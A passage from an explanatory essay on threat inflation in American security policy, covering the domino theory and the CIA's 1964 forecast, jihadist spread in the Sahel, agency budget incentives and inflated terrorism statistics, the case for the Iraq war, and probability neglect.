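So a general collapse is likely only if all the countries depend on the same support and that support fails. Moïse writes that the communist governments of Eastern Europe gave up one after another, almost without a fight, once it became clear in 1989 that the Soviet Union would no longer intervene to save them. Something similar happened within Afghanistan in August 2021, when the Taliban captured their first provincial capital on the 6th and entered Kabul on the 15th. The government's soldiers had all depended on the same American air support and maintenance crews, and each garrison that surrendered gave the next one less reason to hold out. Someone who predicts a regional collapse should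 therefore be able to name the common support. In Southeast Asia that would have been the American guarantee, but several of the countries on Eisenhower's list had never relied on it much.

### What the CIA expected and what happened

On 17 March 1964 the National Security Council made the domino theory part of formal American policy on Vietnam. According to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history the CIA published, the administration did not ask the agency whether the theory was true until some weeks later. The Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior CIA analysts, answered on 9 June.

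In *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"?* (1964), the CIA's Board of National Estimates assumed a clear communist victory in both countries. It thought Cambodia might fall quickly, but that probably no other state in the Far East would. Any further spread would take time, during which events might turn against the communists. The Board also thought the domino image was wrong, because it expected the loss to affect every country directly and at the same time, "instead of a shock wave passing from one nation to the next". It thought the United States could still deter China and North Vietnam from open aggression as long as it held its bases on the islands from the Philippines to Japan.

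The Board expected the loss of Vietnam to be "profoundly damaging to the US position in the Far East" and to encourage the more active revolutionary movements in poor countries to some degree. The main reason for the damage was that the United States had promised so often and so publicly to prevent the loss. Using the domino theory to rally support therefore added to the damage, because each official who announced that the whole of Asia depended on Vietnam made losing it more humiliating.

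The CIA's history reports no sign that the memorandum affected policy. In September the agency's own director, John McCone, said at a meeting with the president that losing Vietnam would lead to losing Southeast Asia.

South Vietnam surrendered on 30 April 1975. The table compares what followed with the Board's forecast and with the stronger predictions American leaders made between 1954 and 1965.

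| | Strong domino forecasts | The CIA's Board, June 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Falls | Might fall quickly | Fell to its own communists about two weeks before South Vietnam did |
| Thailand | Falls "almost automatically" | Turns neutral and cooperates less with the United States | Had American forces leave in 1976, but did not become communist |
| Burma | Falls | Hardly changes | Did not fall |
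| Indonesia | Falls | Becomes bolder against Malaysia | Remained under an anti-communist general |
| Japan | Ends up in the communist camp | Makes a few concessions over American bases | Remained an American ally |

Laos also became communist in 1975. Moïse explains that Vietnam's communists could have completed their victory there much earlier, but held back until they had won South Vietnam. The communists then fought one another: Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, China attacked Vietnam two months later, and in the 1980s China and Thailand were allies against Vietnam. The domino theorists had rarely said which communists would take over the region, so they had not considered that those communists might be enemies.

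The Board's forecast was clearly better, particularly on Thailand. But the Board was predicting what would follow a defeat in 1964, and the defeat came eleven years later.

### The claim that the war bought time

The best argument from defenders of the domino theory is that it was true in the early 1960s, and that the American war protected Southeast Asia until the region was strong enough to resist communism on its own. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister throughout the war, argued this for the rest of his life.

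The region was more fragile in 1965 than in 1975. In 1965 Indonesia had one of the largest communist parties in the world, with around three million members, and was fighting an undeclared war against Malaysia. By 1975 the Indonesian army had destroyed the party, the fighting with Malaysia had ended, and China was on speaking terms with Washington. So the survival of Thailand and Indonesia after 1975 doesn't prove they would have survived a communist victory in Vietnam ten years earlier.

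The defence also depends on the war having caused the improvement, and the case for that is much weaker. The most detailed version is that the American stand in Vietnam gave Indonesia's officers the confidence to crush the communists in 1965. Moïse calls the evidence "very thin", and the officers had a more immediate motive, because conspirators they linked to the party had just murdered six of their generals. Governments in the Philippines and Malaya had already beaten their main communist insurgencies by 1960, years before American combat troops landed in Vietnam. American military spending did help Thailand's economy, but the United States could have done that more cheaply than by fighting a war with half a million troops.

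In 1961 the State and Defense Departments told President John F. Kennedy that if South Vietnam fell, it was a "near certainty" that the rest of Southeast Asia and Indonesia would give in to communism. They already knew that Burma and the other countries in this forecast had survived the communist victory in China, a vastly larger country than South Vietnam. The evidence supported serious concern about Laos, Cambodia and perhaps Thailand, but calling the fall of the rest nearly certain was threat inflation. This is true even though we can't know what would have happened if the United States had not gone to war in 1965.

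### How far political change spreads

Domino theorists seldom asked how strongly a change in one country affects the next. Leeson and Dean (2009), in *The Democratic Domino Theory*, estimated this for democracy, using data on more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. They scored each country from −10 (total autocracy) to +10 (total democracy) and compared its change in score over four years with the average change among the countries on its borders. They estimated that countries "caught" about 11 percent of their neighbours' change. When they also allowed for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide events, most of their estimates fell to about half that or less.

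They give the example of the United States dropping from a score of 10 to 3, which was Iran's score in 2000. Canada, whose only neighbour is the United States, would drop by about 0.8 of a point. Mexico would drop by less than 0.3, because its other neighbours, Guatemala and Belize, would dilute the effect. At this rate a change dies out quickly, because only about 1 percent of it (11 percent of 11 percent) reaches a country two borders away. *Comparing the Spread of Capitalism and Democracy* applied the same method to capitalism and found that it spreads about as slowly.

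These are averages for political institutions, and Leeson and Dean accept that communism might spread to neighboring countries more strongly than democracy does. An average over 150 years can also hide a rare cascade like that of 1989. Still, the averages show that cascades are unusual, so a forecaster who expects one needs a specific reason.

Other scholars have tested the claim about credibility by studying how governments react to a rising power. Governments can join others to resist it, which is called balancing, or side with it, which is called bandwagoning. Jervis and Snyder's *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991) collects essays on the question, with cases from American and Soviet strategy and from earlier periods. One contributor, Stephen Walt, has surveyed alliances in the Middle East and southwest Asia and concluded that states usually balance. If he is right, one country's fall should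 make its neighbours more determined to resist, as it did when Thailand turned to China. Another contributor, Deborah Larson, argued that weak regimes often bandwagon because siding with a threatening power can stop it from supporting rebels against them. Schweller thinks bandwagoning is much more common than Walt allows, since states also join the winner in the hope of sharing the gains.

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) concluded that leaders often wrongly expect other states to bandwagon, or side with a growing power, but made a partial exception for small states that can do little against one. The exception matters here because the neighbours of a country that has just fallen to an insurgency are often small and weak. Jervis also noticed that statesmen are inconsistent, since they expect other countries to resist when their own side gains ground but expect any loss of their own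 to lead to further losses.

Scholars still disagree about whether a state that backs down in one place invites challenges in another. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) reports that a 1965 Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's own research found that countries that act irresolutely face more new challenges, although they accept that policymakers sometimes overestimate the effect. A scholar they had criticised replied in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, that her study had tested a narrower question, whether failing to carry out one threat makes the next one ineffective. Both could be right, because a state that backs down might face more challenges and still win most of them when it makes a threat.

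Hopf, a political scientist, studied the lessons that Soviet leaders drew from conflicts in the Third World. Deterrence theory implies that the American defeat in Vietnam should have taught them that the United States lacked resolve. Hopf treats this as a crucial test of the theory and concludes that it "does not pass". Fighting on can also damage a reputation. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation, argues that wars make a public weary, and that foreign governments notice this and expect less resolve in future. It still finds that backing down is harmful, other things being equal. But the United States backed down in Vietnam only after a long war. In December 1975 the US Senate voted to cut off covert aid to the factions fighting a Soviet-backed movement in Angola, and it is hard to say whether the defeat or the public's weariness did more to make America look irresolute.

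By 2020 the two camps had moved closer. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, welcomed a step toward consensus that reputation matters, with more attention to when it does. This view supports the CIA's warning about American prestige much better than it supports Eisenhower's row of dominoes.

### Safe havens and the caliphate

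After 2001 officials rarely mentioned dominoes, but they often reasoned about jihadists in the same way. In October 2005 President George W. Bush said that the militants in Iraq believed control of one country would let them overthrow every moderate government in the region and build an empire from Spain to Indonesia. American officials had just released a letter they attributed to al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, which described similar stages. Bush therefore had fair evidence of al-Qaeda's aims, but very little evidence that it could achieve any of them. He also expected American success to spread from one country to others, and had predicted that a free Iraq would be "a watershed event in the global democratic revolution".

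The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, came closest to fulfilling the prediction. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and declared a caliphate, a single state for all Muslims. Within a year groups in Libya, Egypt, Nigeria and Afghanistan had pledged allegiance to it. Its victory encouraged them, but many of their members had been fighting for years under other names, so a map of the new "provinces" made the spread look greater than it was. Neighbouring governments did not side with the caliphate, and several joined the American-led coalition against it. It lost its last village in Syria in March 2019.

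Officials also feared safe havens, territory where a group can train and plan undisturbed. The fear was reasonable, since al-Qaeda had used Afghanistan this way before September 11. In March 2009 President Barack Obama warned that if the Afghan government fell to the Taliban, the country would again be a base for terrorists. After it fell in 2021, al-Zawahiri moved to Kabul, where an American drone killed him the following July. Attacks by the Pakistani Taliban, an allied movement across the border, increased sharply. But in the four years after the takeover, al-Qaeda did not attack the United States from Afghanistan, and jihadists did not overthrow any neighbouring government. Obama was right that terrorists would find shelter there, but a group with shelter still has several steps to take before it can attack another continent.

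### The Sahel

The Sahel, the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara, is the hardest case for anyone who dismisses domino reasoning. The conflict there began after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011 and Tuareg fighters who had served him went home to Mali with their weapons. In 2012 they and several jihadist groups drove the Malian army out of the north, and the jihadists then pushed the Tuareg separatists aside. French troops retook the northern towns in early 2013, but the jihadists regrouped in the countryside.

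By 2015 they were fighting in central Mali, and soon afterwards in Burkina Faso and western Niger. In 2017 al-Qaeda's followers in the region formed an alliance known as JNIM, which fought both the governments and a local branch of the Islamic State. By 2023 more than two million people in Burkina Faso had fled their homes. JNIM also moved south toward the coast. In April 2025 it killed more than 50 soldiers in northern Benin, and that October it claimed its first attack in Nigeria. By then it had also begun attacking the fuel convoys that supply Mali's capital, Bamako, which caused such severe shortages that the government closed the country's schools for two weeks.

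The insurgency in northern Mali did spread, mostly through fighters who crossed borders and recruited people with grievances against their own governments. Anyone who said in 2012 that it was a purely local problem was badly wrong. The insurgency also helped bring down governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers who seized power between 2020 and 2023 cited worsening security as a reason.

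Even so, the jihadists spread more slowly and less evenly than a domino theorist would have predicted. They took about nine years to get from northern Mali to regular attacks in Benin and Togo, and by the end of 2025 they had not captured any national capital. They had repeatedly attacked Mauritania, which has the longest border with Mali of any country, but it had not suffered a major attack since 2011. Its government had reorganised its desert patrols and persuaded some imprisoned jihadists to renounce violence. It has denied persistent allegations that it made a secret truce with al-Qaeda.

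## How budgets and agencies' interests enlarge a threat

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman argues that interests do more than honest mistakes to inflate threats, because the organisations that tell the public about a threat are often the ones that receive money to fight it. The officials who counted thousands of sleepers, or expected a row of countries to fall, may have made honest mistakes, but Friedman thinks scholars settle on this explanation too easily. If leaders merely misjudge threats, scholars can offer to correct them, and the usual remedies, such as better intelligence, endanger nobody's budget.

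### Who gains, who pays and who knows

Friedman starts from the fact that a security policy benefits a few organisations a lot and costs everyone else a little. If 150 million taxpayers share the bill for a programme that costs $300 million a year, each pays $2. Even if the programme is a complete waste, a taxpayer who spent an evening finding that out would lose time worth more than $2. Economists call this rational ignorance. The agency that runs the programme, however, can employ people full time to defend it.

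Taxpayers also have little reason to organise. Anyone who campaigned against the programme and won would save every taxpayer $2, including those who did nothing, so most people wait for someone else to campaign. Friedman takes this free-rider problem from the economist Mancur Olson.

Taxpayers would find it hard to check a threat even if they tried. Few organisations can photograph foreign missiles or find out what militants in a remote part of Pakistan are planning, and governments keep much of what they learn secret. Reporters depend on officials who can stop talking to them. So the public gets most of its information about threats from the agencies that fight them, and hardly anyone has both the knowledge and the motive to object when those agencies exaggerate.

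Budgets and agencies' interests can enlarge a threat without anyone planning it. Friedman quotes Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defence secretary, as saying that many separate decisions by the armed services, contractors, unions and local politicians "have the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one". Presidents usually go along with the agencies because fighting them takes time and political support. Once a president has signed a budget, he has to defend it, and the easiest way is to repeat the agencies' arguments.

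Friedman does not expect governments to exaggerate every threat. He thinks the response depends on how the gains and costs of responding fall.

| | Many people each pay a little | A few people pay a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people gain a lot** | Expensive, aggressive policy | Open dispute and a more balanced response |
| **Many people each gain a little** | Indifference | Little or no response |

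The Vietnam draft concentrated the burden of the war on young men who might have to fight. They had a strong reason to learn about the war, and Friedman says they became better informed and more likely to oppose it.

Friedman also concludes that governments respond slowly to new threats because their agencies have trained staff and promoted leaders to deal with old ones. A new enemy might require different skills and different leaders, so the current leaders have little reason to draw attention to it. He says the United States has a separate Drug Enforcement Administration because the FBI was reluctant to chase drug criminals. He also concludes that old fears outlast their causes, since an agency does not disappear along with its enemy. It may even talk more about a danger that has faded, because its budget is then at risk.

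Some interests discourage threat inflation. The army and the air force compete for money and can expose each other's exaggerations. But Friedman notes that each American service has received roughly the same share of the defence budget since the 1960s, so they gain more by arguing for a larger total. A president who wants to cut military spending or end a war has reason to play threats down. The CIA has more reason than the armed services to get threats right because its mission is to be accurate, and its sober 1964 forecast about the dominoes is consistent with this.

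### The National Asset Database

Critics of American counterterrorism often cite the National Asset Database, a list of places that the Department of Homeland Security thought might need protection. According to *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, the list began in 2003 with 160 sites. Under pressure from Congress, officials expanded it to 1,849 that year. They then asked state and local governments for more, and by January 2006 the list had 77,069 entries, nearly 500 times the original number.

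The database's entries included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, the Mule Day Parade, a bean festival and 1,305 casinos. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state, while New York had 5,687 and California 3,212. New York had only 2 percent of the listed banking and finance sites, which ranked it between North Dakota and Missouri. In the database, 11,018 entries were labeled nationally significant, 32,631 were labeled not significant, and the rest were undecided.

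The inspectors found little evidence that states had padded the list to win federal grants. They mostly blamed vague instructions and a policy of accepting whatever the states sent. State officials told the inspectors that they preferred a short, accurate list and worried that they had left things out. Many did not know that the department had kept the first batch of entries, and one wanted it deleted. In 2005 the managers who awarded grants made little use of the database because they did not know it well or did not trust it, though they used it more the next year.

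According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the department also described the database as an inventory from which to draw up other lists, not an estimate of danger, and kept a separate list of about 2,200 critical sites. That is a fair defence, since listing a petting zoo does not imply that terrorists want to attack it. The inspectors replied that useless entries still wasted time, because staff had to filter them out for every analysis.

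A different list fits Friedman's model better. In *9/11 Five Years After* (John Mueller, Ervin and colleagues, 2006), a debate over whether Americans had become safer, Mueller recalled that in 2003 planners had named seven cities as likely targets. The choice was unpopular in cities left out, such as Columbus, Ohio. The list soon grew to 30 cities and by 2005 to 73. Listed cities could receive federal grants, so each city had a strong reason to get on the list, while the cost of adding one more was spread across the country.

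### Fusion centres

The federal government also pays for fusion centres, offices where local police and federal agencies share intelligence. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined them for two years and reported in October 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), it reviewed more than 600 intelligence reports that the centres had produced in about a year and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The Department of Homeland Security had decided not to publish nearly a third of the reports. According to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, one centre had written about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and official estimates of the federal cost ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

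The department called the inquiry outdated and inaccurate, and said the senators had ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. It credited fusion centres with helping to uncover plots, including Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway. But an intercepted email had already led investigators to Zazi, so a fusion centre probably helped with an investigation that was already under way.

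Friedman says congressional committees usually protect the agencies they oversee. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that the full Senate committee denounced its subcommittee's findings and praised the centres for their "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The centres survived, but interest groups do not silence all criticism, since a Democrat and a Republican had led the subcommittee's inquiry together.

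The fusion centres are better evidence of waste than of threat inflation. A pointless report about a reading list does not make the public think al-Qaeda is stronger unless someone later counts it as evidence of terrorist activity.

### How the Justice Department counted terrorism cases

Justice Department officials and Congress used statistics on arrests and convictions to help decide budgets. The department's counterterrorism funding rose from $737 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $3.6 billion in 2006. Auditors from the department's Office of the Inspector General tested 26 statistics for *The Department of Justice's Internal Controls Over Terrorism Reporting* (2007) and found 24 of them wrong. They considered 20 of the errors significant, meaning the figure was at least 10 percent too high or too low.

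Federal prosecutors counted many people with no links to terrorism as "anti-terrorism" defendants. For example, in an operation that began in November 2001, agents checked airport workers' papers and arrested those who had used false documents to get their jobs. Other such cases involved drugs or ordinary immigration offences. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Justice Department Spokesman Dean Boyd* (2007), Boyd replied that the arrests were meant to keep terrorists out of vulnerable places, and that the department counted them separately from actual terrorism cases. Counting these arrests as anti-terrorism work is a reasonable way to record how prosecutors spend their time, but the total misleads anyone who takes it as a number of terrorists. Boyd said the department would rename the category, and that officials used the prosecutors' figures mainly to allocate resources.

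Even so, the audit does not show that the whole department was exaggerating. The FBI reported too many terrorism convictions but too few terrorist threats, and an agency trying to frighten Congress would be unlikely to understate threats. The Criminal Division understated its work in eight of the nine figures that the auditors checked. Staff often collected numbers by telephone or email and kept poor records, which can make a figure too high or too low.

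Agents and prosecutors labelled a case as terrorism when they opened it, and often kept the label after finding no link to terrorism. This inflated the count of convictions even if nobody lied. They had little reason to correct the label, because doing so would only have made their work look less important.

Six years later, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2013) rechecked the prosecutors' figures and found all 11 wrong again, eight of them significantly. In its samples, prosecutors had overstated the number of guilty terrorism defendants by 13 percent for 2009 and 26 percent for 2010. These results support Friedman's model more than the first audit does, because the prosecutors had known about the problem for years. The department's National Security Division did better. The Inspector General found errors in four of five statistics there, but none of the errors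 appeared to be significant.

### Rewards for finding plots, and the dispute over stings

Terrorist attacks in the United States are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of how well the FBI did its job. The bureau therefore counts activity, including "disruptions". The official definition of a disruption, which the blogger Patrick Durusau reproduced, covers arrests, seizures of assets and anything else that impairs what "key threat actors" can do. By the end of September 2015 the FBI had counted 440.

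The bureau also sets itself a target for disruptions. In The Intercept's *FBI Won't Explain Its Bizarre New Way of Measuring Its Success* (2016), the former FBI agent Michael German says this seems to create an incentive "to gin up cases where no real threat might exist". An agent who spends six months establishing that a suspect is harmless does useful work but adds nothing to the total. German is describing an incentive, and it would take evidence from actual cases to show that agents acted on it.

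Critics cite sting operations as that evidence. In these operations, an informant or undercover agent poses as a terrorist and offers to help a suspect carry out an attack. In Newburgh, New York, an informant offered James Cromitie $250,000 to take part in a plot, and Cromitie recruited three other men. In May 2009 they planted what they believed were bombs outside Jewish sites in the Bronx. The FBI had made the devices, which could not explode. The judge, Colleen McMahon, gave the men 25 years each, the shortest sentence the law allowed, but said that no plot had existed before the government created one. She ordered the release of three of them in 2023 and of Cromitie in 2024.

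The FBI defends these stings by arguing that a person willing to plant a bomb may eventually meet someone who can supply a real one, and that agents give suspects chances to back out. In Portland, Oregon, in 2010, undercover agents told 19-year-old Mohamed Mohamud that he could help the cause peacefully, even just by praying. He chose to set off what he thought was a car bomb at a crowded Christmas tree lighting. Attorney General Eric Holder said that people who called this entrapment did not have their facts straight. Juries have mostly agreed with the government, including in Newburgh, where an appeals court upheld the convictions.

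The FBI also has reason to fear letting suspects go. It looked into Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011 and closed the inquiry, and two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Agents investigated Omar Mateen for ten months from 2013, partly with informants, and closed that case too. In 2016 he killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. But Mateen's case also suggests that the people stings catch, who are willing to plot with a stranger, may not be the people most likely to attack.

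Stings can be worthwhile and still inflate the threat. Suppose stings lead to 20 convictions, and two of those convicted would otherwise have killed someone. The stings may well have been justified, but an official who announces 20 foiled attacks makes the danger look ten times as large as it was. Nobody knows the real proportion, because investigators cannot observe what a suspect would have done without the informant.

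### A self-interested warning that was true

The FBI had asked for more money before the September 11 attacks too. Risen and Johnston's *F.B.I. was Warned it could not Meet Terrorism Threat* describes a top-secret internal report that reached the bureau's leaders in August 2001. The report graded each field office on its ability to deal with terrorism and rated most of the major offices red, meaning they could not counter the threat in their region. The bureau had almost no intelligence on al-Qaeda's plans inside the country.

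FBI officials later said they had written the report to support a budget request. That month Attorney General John Ashcroft turned down the acting director's request for extra counterterrorism money, and on 10 September he rejected an increase of $58 million. A Justice Department official said Ashcroft's budget staff had never received the report.

The FBI stood to gain from this warning, but the warning was not inflated, and dismissing it because the bureau wanted money would have been a serious mistake. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998, and intercepted calls connected extremists abroad with people in the United States. Agencies with no claim on the FBI's budget were also worried. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2017), the president's daily intelligence brief of 6 August was the 36th that year to include an item on al-Qaeda.

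The episode supports part of Friedman's model. Al-Qaeda was a fairly new kind of enemy, and the government responded slowly. *Changing Homeland Security* (Bellavita, 2022) quotes the 9/11 Commission's description of a government "built in a different era to confront different dangers". One official told Risen and Johnston that the FBI had known how to go after a bank robber but needed to get better at collecting information. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix suggested a survey of Arab students at flight schools, and headquarters had not acted on it by 11 September.

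But Friedman also expects agencies not to promote threats that would force them to change how they work, and Dale Watson, the FBI's counterterrorism chief, was promoting such a threat. Friedman could answer that Watson's part of the bureau would have gained. That may be true, but if researchers can always find somebody who gains from a warning and somebody else who gains from silence, the model can explain any outcome. To test it, they have to say beforehand who will gain and which threats those people will therefore exaggerate.

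### Self-interest, sincere belief and the duty to warn

Officials can have selfish reasons to warn even when no money is at stake. In *Political Scientist Dominic Tierney Describes Dilemma of Homeland Security in TNR* (Kutish 2008), Tierney says that an official who puts the threat in perspective gets no credit if there is no attack, and "if there is, that's the end of their career". Suppose such an official privately thinks the chance of an attack is 1 percent. Reassuring the public carries a 1 percent chance of ending the official's career and no reward, while a warning has almost no downside for the official. The official will therefore warn as readily at 1 percent as at 50 percent, and the public cannot tell from the warning how likely an attack is.

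Many people who raise the alarm clearly mean it. The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of John Mueller's book of that name, notes that Mueller did not doubt President George W. Bush's sincerity, even though the war on terrorism made Bush more popular. Clark Ervin, who debated with Mueller in 2006, had been the Department of Homeland Security's first inspector general. His job had been to find the department's failings, yet he thought it was doing far too little and that Americans did not take terrorism seriously enough. Sincere belief explains his position at least as well as self-interest does, though Friedman might say that Ervin's career still depended on the threat, since by then he ran a homeland security programme at the Aspen Institute, a research and policy organisation.

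Private documents can help distinguish these motives. Officials who give a much lower estimate in secret than in public probably don't believe the public one. An estimate that could cost an agency money is more credible than one that could bring money in. The FBI's secret finding in 2005 that it had identified no true sleepers could have cost the bureau money, which suggests that its analysts were trying to get the answer right.

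Some threat inflation would probably remain even if nobody profited from it. The NATO officials whom Jeffrey Friedman surveyed were too ready to accept whatever statements he gave them, including ones about Boko Haram that had no bearing on their budgets.

Both a duty to warn and self-interest lead officials to mention unlikely dangers, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. But an official who only wants to inform the public has no reason to leave out how unlikely the danger is, or to keep repeating a warning after the evidence for it has weakened.

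### Money and priorities in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 American counterterrorism agencies have seemed to follow the president's view of the threat, whereas in Friedman's model the president mostly repeats theirs. Early that year the FBI cut back its domestic terrorism staff, and it later moved many agents to immigration enforcement, a priority of President Donald Trump's. In September a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and 15 days later Trump signed a memorandum, known as NSPM-7, that ordered agencies to pursue what he described as organised left-wing violence.

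In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $12.5 billion for the FBI. *Trump Asks Congress For Massive Counterterrorism Budget Targeting 'Anti-Americanism' And Ideological Dissent*, in International Business Times UK, reports that the request includes money for a new FBI-led centre to carry out the memorandum by identifying suspected domestic terrorists "proactively". Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quotes the request's statement that domestic terrorists "pose an elevated threat to the Homeland". It also quotes Mary Gay Scanlon, a Democratic congresswoman, who said the White House wanted to spy on its opponents.

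Kirk's murder was a good reason to look harder at political violence, but it could not show how many other people were planning attacks. The FBI's attention to domestic terrorism fell and then rose within about a year, and the number of dangerous people is unlikely to have changed that much. The president's priorities explain the reversal better than the bureau's budget interests do. Those interests may matter more later, because the staff of a permanent centre would need a domestic terrorist threat to justify their jobs, whoever is president.

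## How leaders, news media and public fear enlarge a threat

An agency can exaggerate a threat to protect its budget, but a government that wants to start a war usually has to persuade the public. In a democracy, reporters, independent experts and opposition politicians are supposed to expose false claims of danger before anyone acts on them. Political scientists call this open debate the marketplace of ideas. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) tries to explain why it did not correct the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003.

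### Why open debate failed before the Iraq war

Iraq was a state, but the case for war depended partly on its alleged ties to a non-state group, al-Qaeda. Officials said that Saddam Hussein was working with the group, that he had or would soon have weapons of mass destruction, and that nothing would deter him from using them against Americans. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that he was unlikely to use them against Americans unprovoked. Yet in polls that autumn and winter, 70 to 90 percent of Americans said he would sooner or later attack the United States with these weapons.

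Kaufmann thinks the government won support for invading Iraq largely by changing the question. Before 2002 the debate was about whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Officials then began asking whether Hussein would attack Americans at home. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters think containment is working and the other 40 want war. If the government persuades 25 of the 60 that Iraq might attack an American city, and that this risk matters more than the one to Iraq's neighbours, 65 voters will support the war, even if nobody has changed their mind about containment. In actual polls, support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003.

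The White House also controlled which intelligence the public saw. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, it released part of the agencies' estimate but held back forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes central to the claim that Iraq was building a nuclear bomb were not for nuclear use. The public could not read the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion. The government also did not disclose that a captured al-Qaeda planner had told his questioners that the network's leaders had discussed working with Hussein and rejected the idea.

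Officials could also mislead people without saying anything false. In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers "armed by Saddam Hussein". He didn't say that Hussein had helped them, but between 45 and 66 percent of Americans believed it, depending on the poll.

News media repeated official warnings much more readily than doubts. Kaufmann cites a count of the 393 sources quoted about Iraq on the main American television news programmes over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were American officials, and only 4 percent were Americans who expressed scepticism. Reporters may have feared losing access to officials, and they had few prominent opponents to quote. Massing writes in *Now They Tell Us* that many journalists knew of bitter disputes among intelligence analysts but few chose to report them. Later corrections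 had little effect. A year after the invasion, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

The opposition was divided, and many Democrats feared looking weak. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. Like the officials Dominic Tierney described, they could expect little credit for correctly playing down a threat and much of the blame if an attack followed. Rosenberg points out that exaggerating a threat can also damage politicians. In 2012 President Barack Obama mocked his opponent Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat, and Romney suffered politically. But Rosenberg thinks this was mainly because Romney seemed to be underestimating al-Qaeda.

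Kaufmann is least convincing about the intelligence agencies. He says that the errors did not come from them and that officials coerced analysts into useful conclusions. Later inquiries by the Senate intelligence committee and a presidential commission found no evidence that analysts had changed their judgements on Iraq's weapons under pressure, and most of the errors were the analysts' own. His evidence about politicians is much better, particularly on how they left out the dissents in the estimates and suggested a link between Iraq and September 11.

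Kaufmann also warns that such failures could recur, because the president's control of secrets and authority in foreign policy are built into the American political system, though he says one case cannot predict the future. Ronald Krebs disputed this in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005). In passages that appear in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), Krebs argues that the shock of September 11 mattered far more than presidential power, and that it made Americans think about what was possible instead of what was probable, which left opponents of the war without a winning argument. Daniel Nexon, who wrote the blog post, mostly agrees but sees a danger of circular reasoning, since the opposition's failure does not prove that a better one would also have failed. Iraq alone cannot settle the disagreement,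 because the president's advantages and the shock were both present.

### How vivid harm crowds out probability

Krebs's argument draws on a finding in psychology. The law professor Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible harm arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined study. Some were told they risked a $20 penalty, and others a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The probability also varied between participants. The table shows the median amounts they offered.

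| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the outcome became 99 times as likely, people offered 18 times as much to avoid losing money but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. If people react to terrorism in the same way, a leader can alarm them by describing an attack vividly, with little need to claim that it is likely.

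Nobody in this experiment paid anything or faced a shock. A later project repeated a different experiment from the same paper, about attractive outcomes, and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. That is a reason for caution about the paper, but other researchers have found results like the paper's for unpleasant outcomes. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, by Philips, Pachur and colleagues, reviews studies in which people chose between medicines with different side effects, and then between losses of money they had rated as bad as the side effects. People were more likely to ignore the probabilities when choosing between medicines, though in one study up to 30 percent still weighed them.

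Alarming claims also tend to influence people more than reassuring ones. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the economist Kip Viscusi gave people a high and a low estimate of the same risk, one from the government and one from industry. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whichever source it came from. So a news programme that interviews an alarmed official and a calm expert may leave its viewers more worried than the average of the two views would justify.

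*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) adds that terrorists seem to understand all this and exploit it. But fear may not be the emotion that matters most for policy. In an experiment with news stories, *Social Identity and Group Emotion* (Bradshaw and Kenski, 2019) found that coverage of terrorist threats affected support for antiterrorism policies through people's anger as Americans, not their fear. If so, telling people that another attack is unlikely may not change their minds, because they can be just as angry about the last one.

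### Whether terror warnings help presidents

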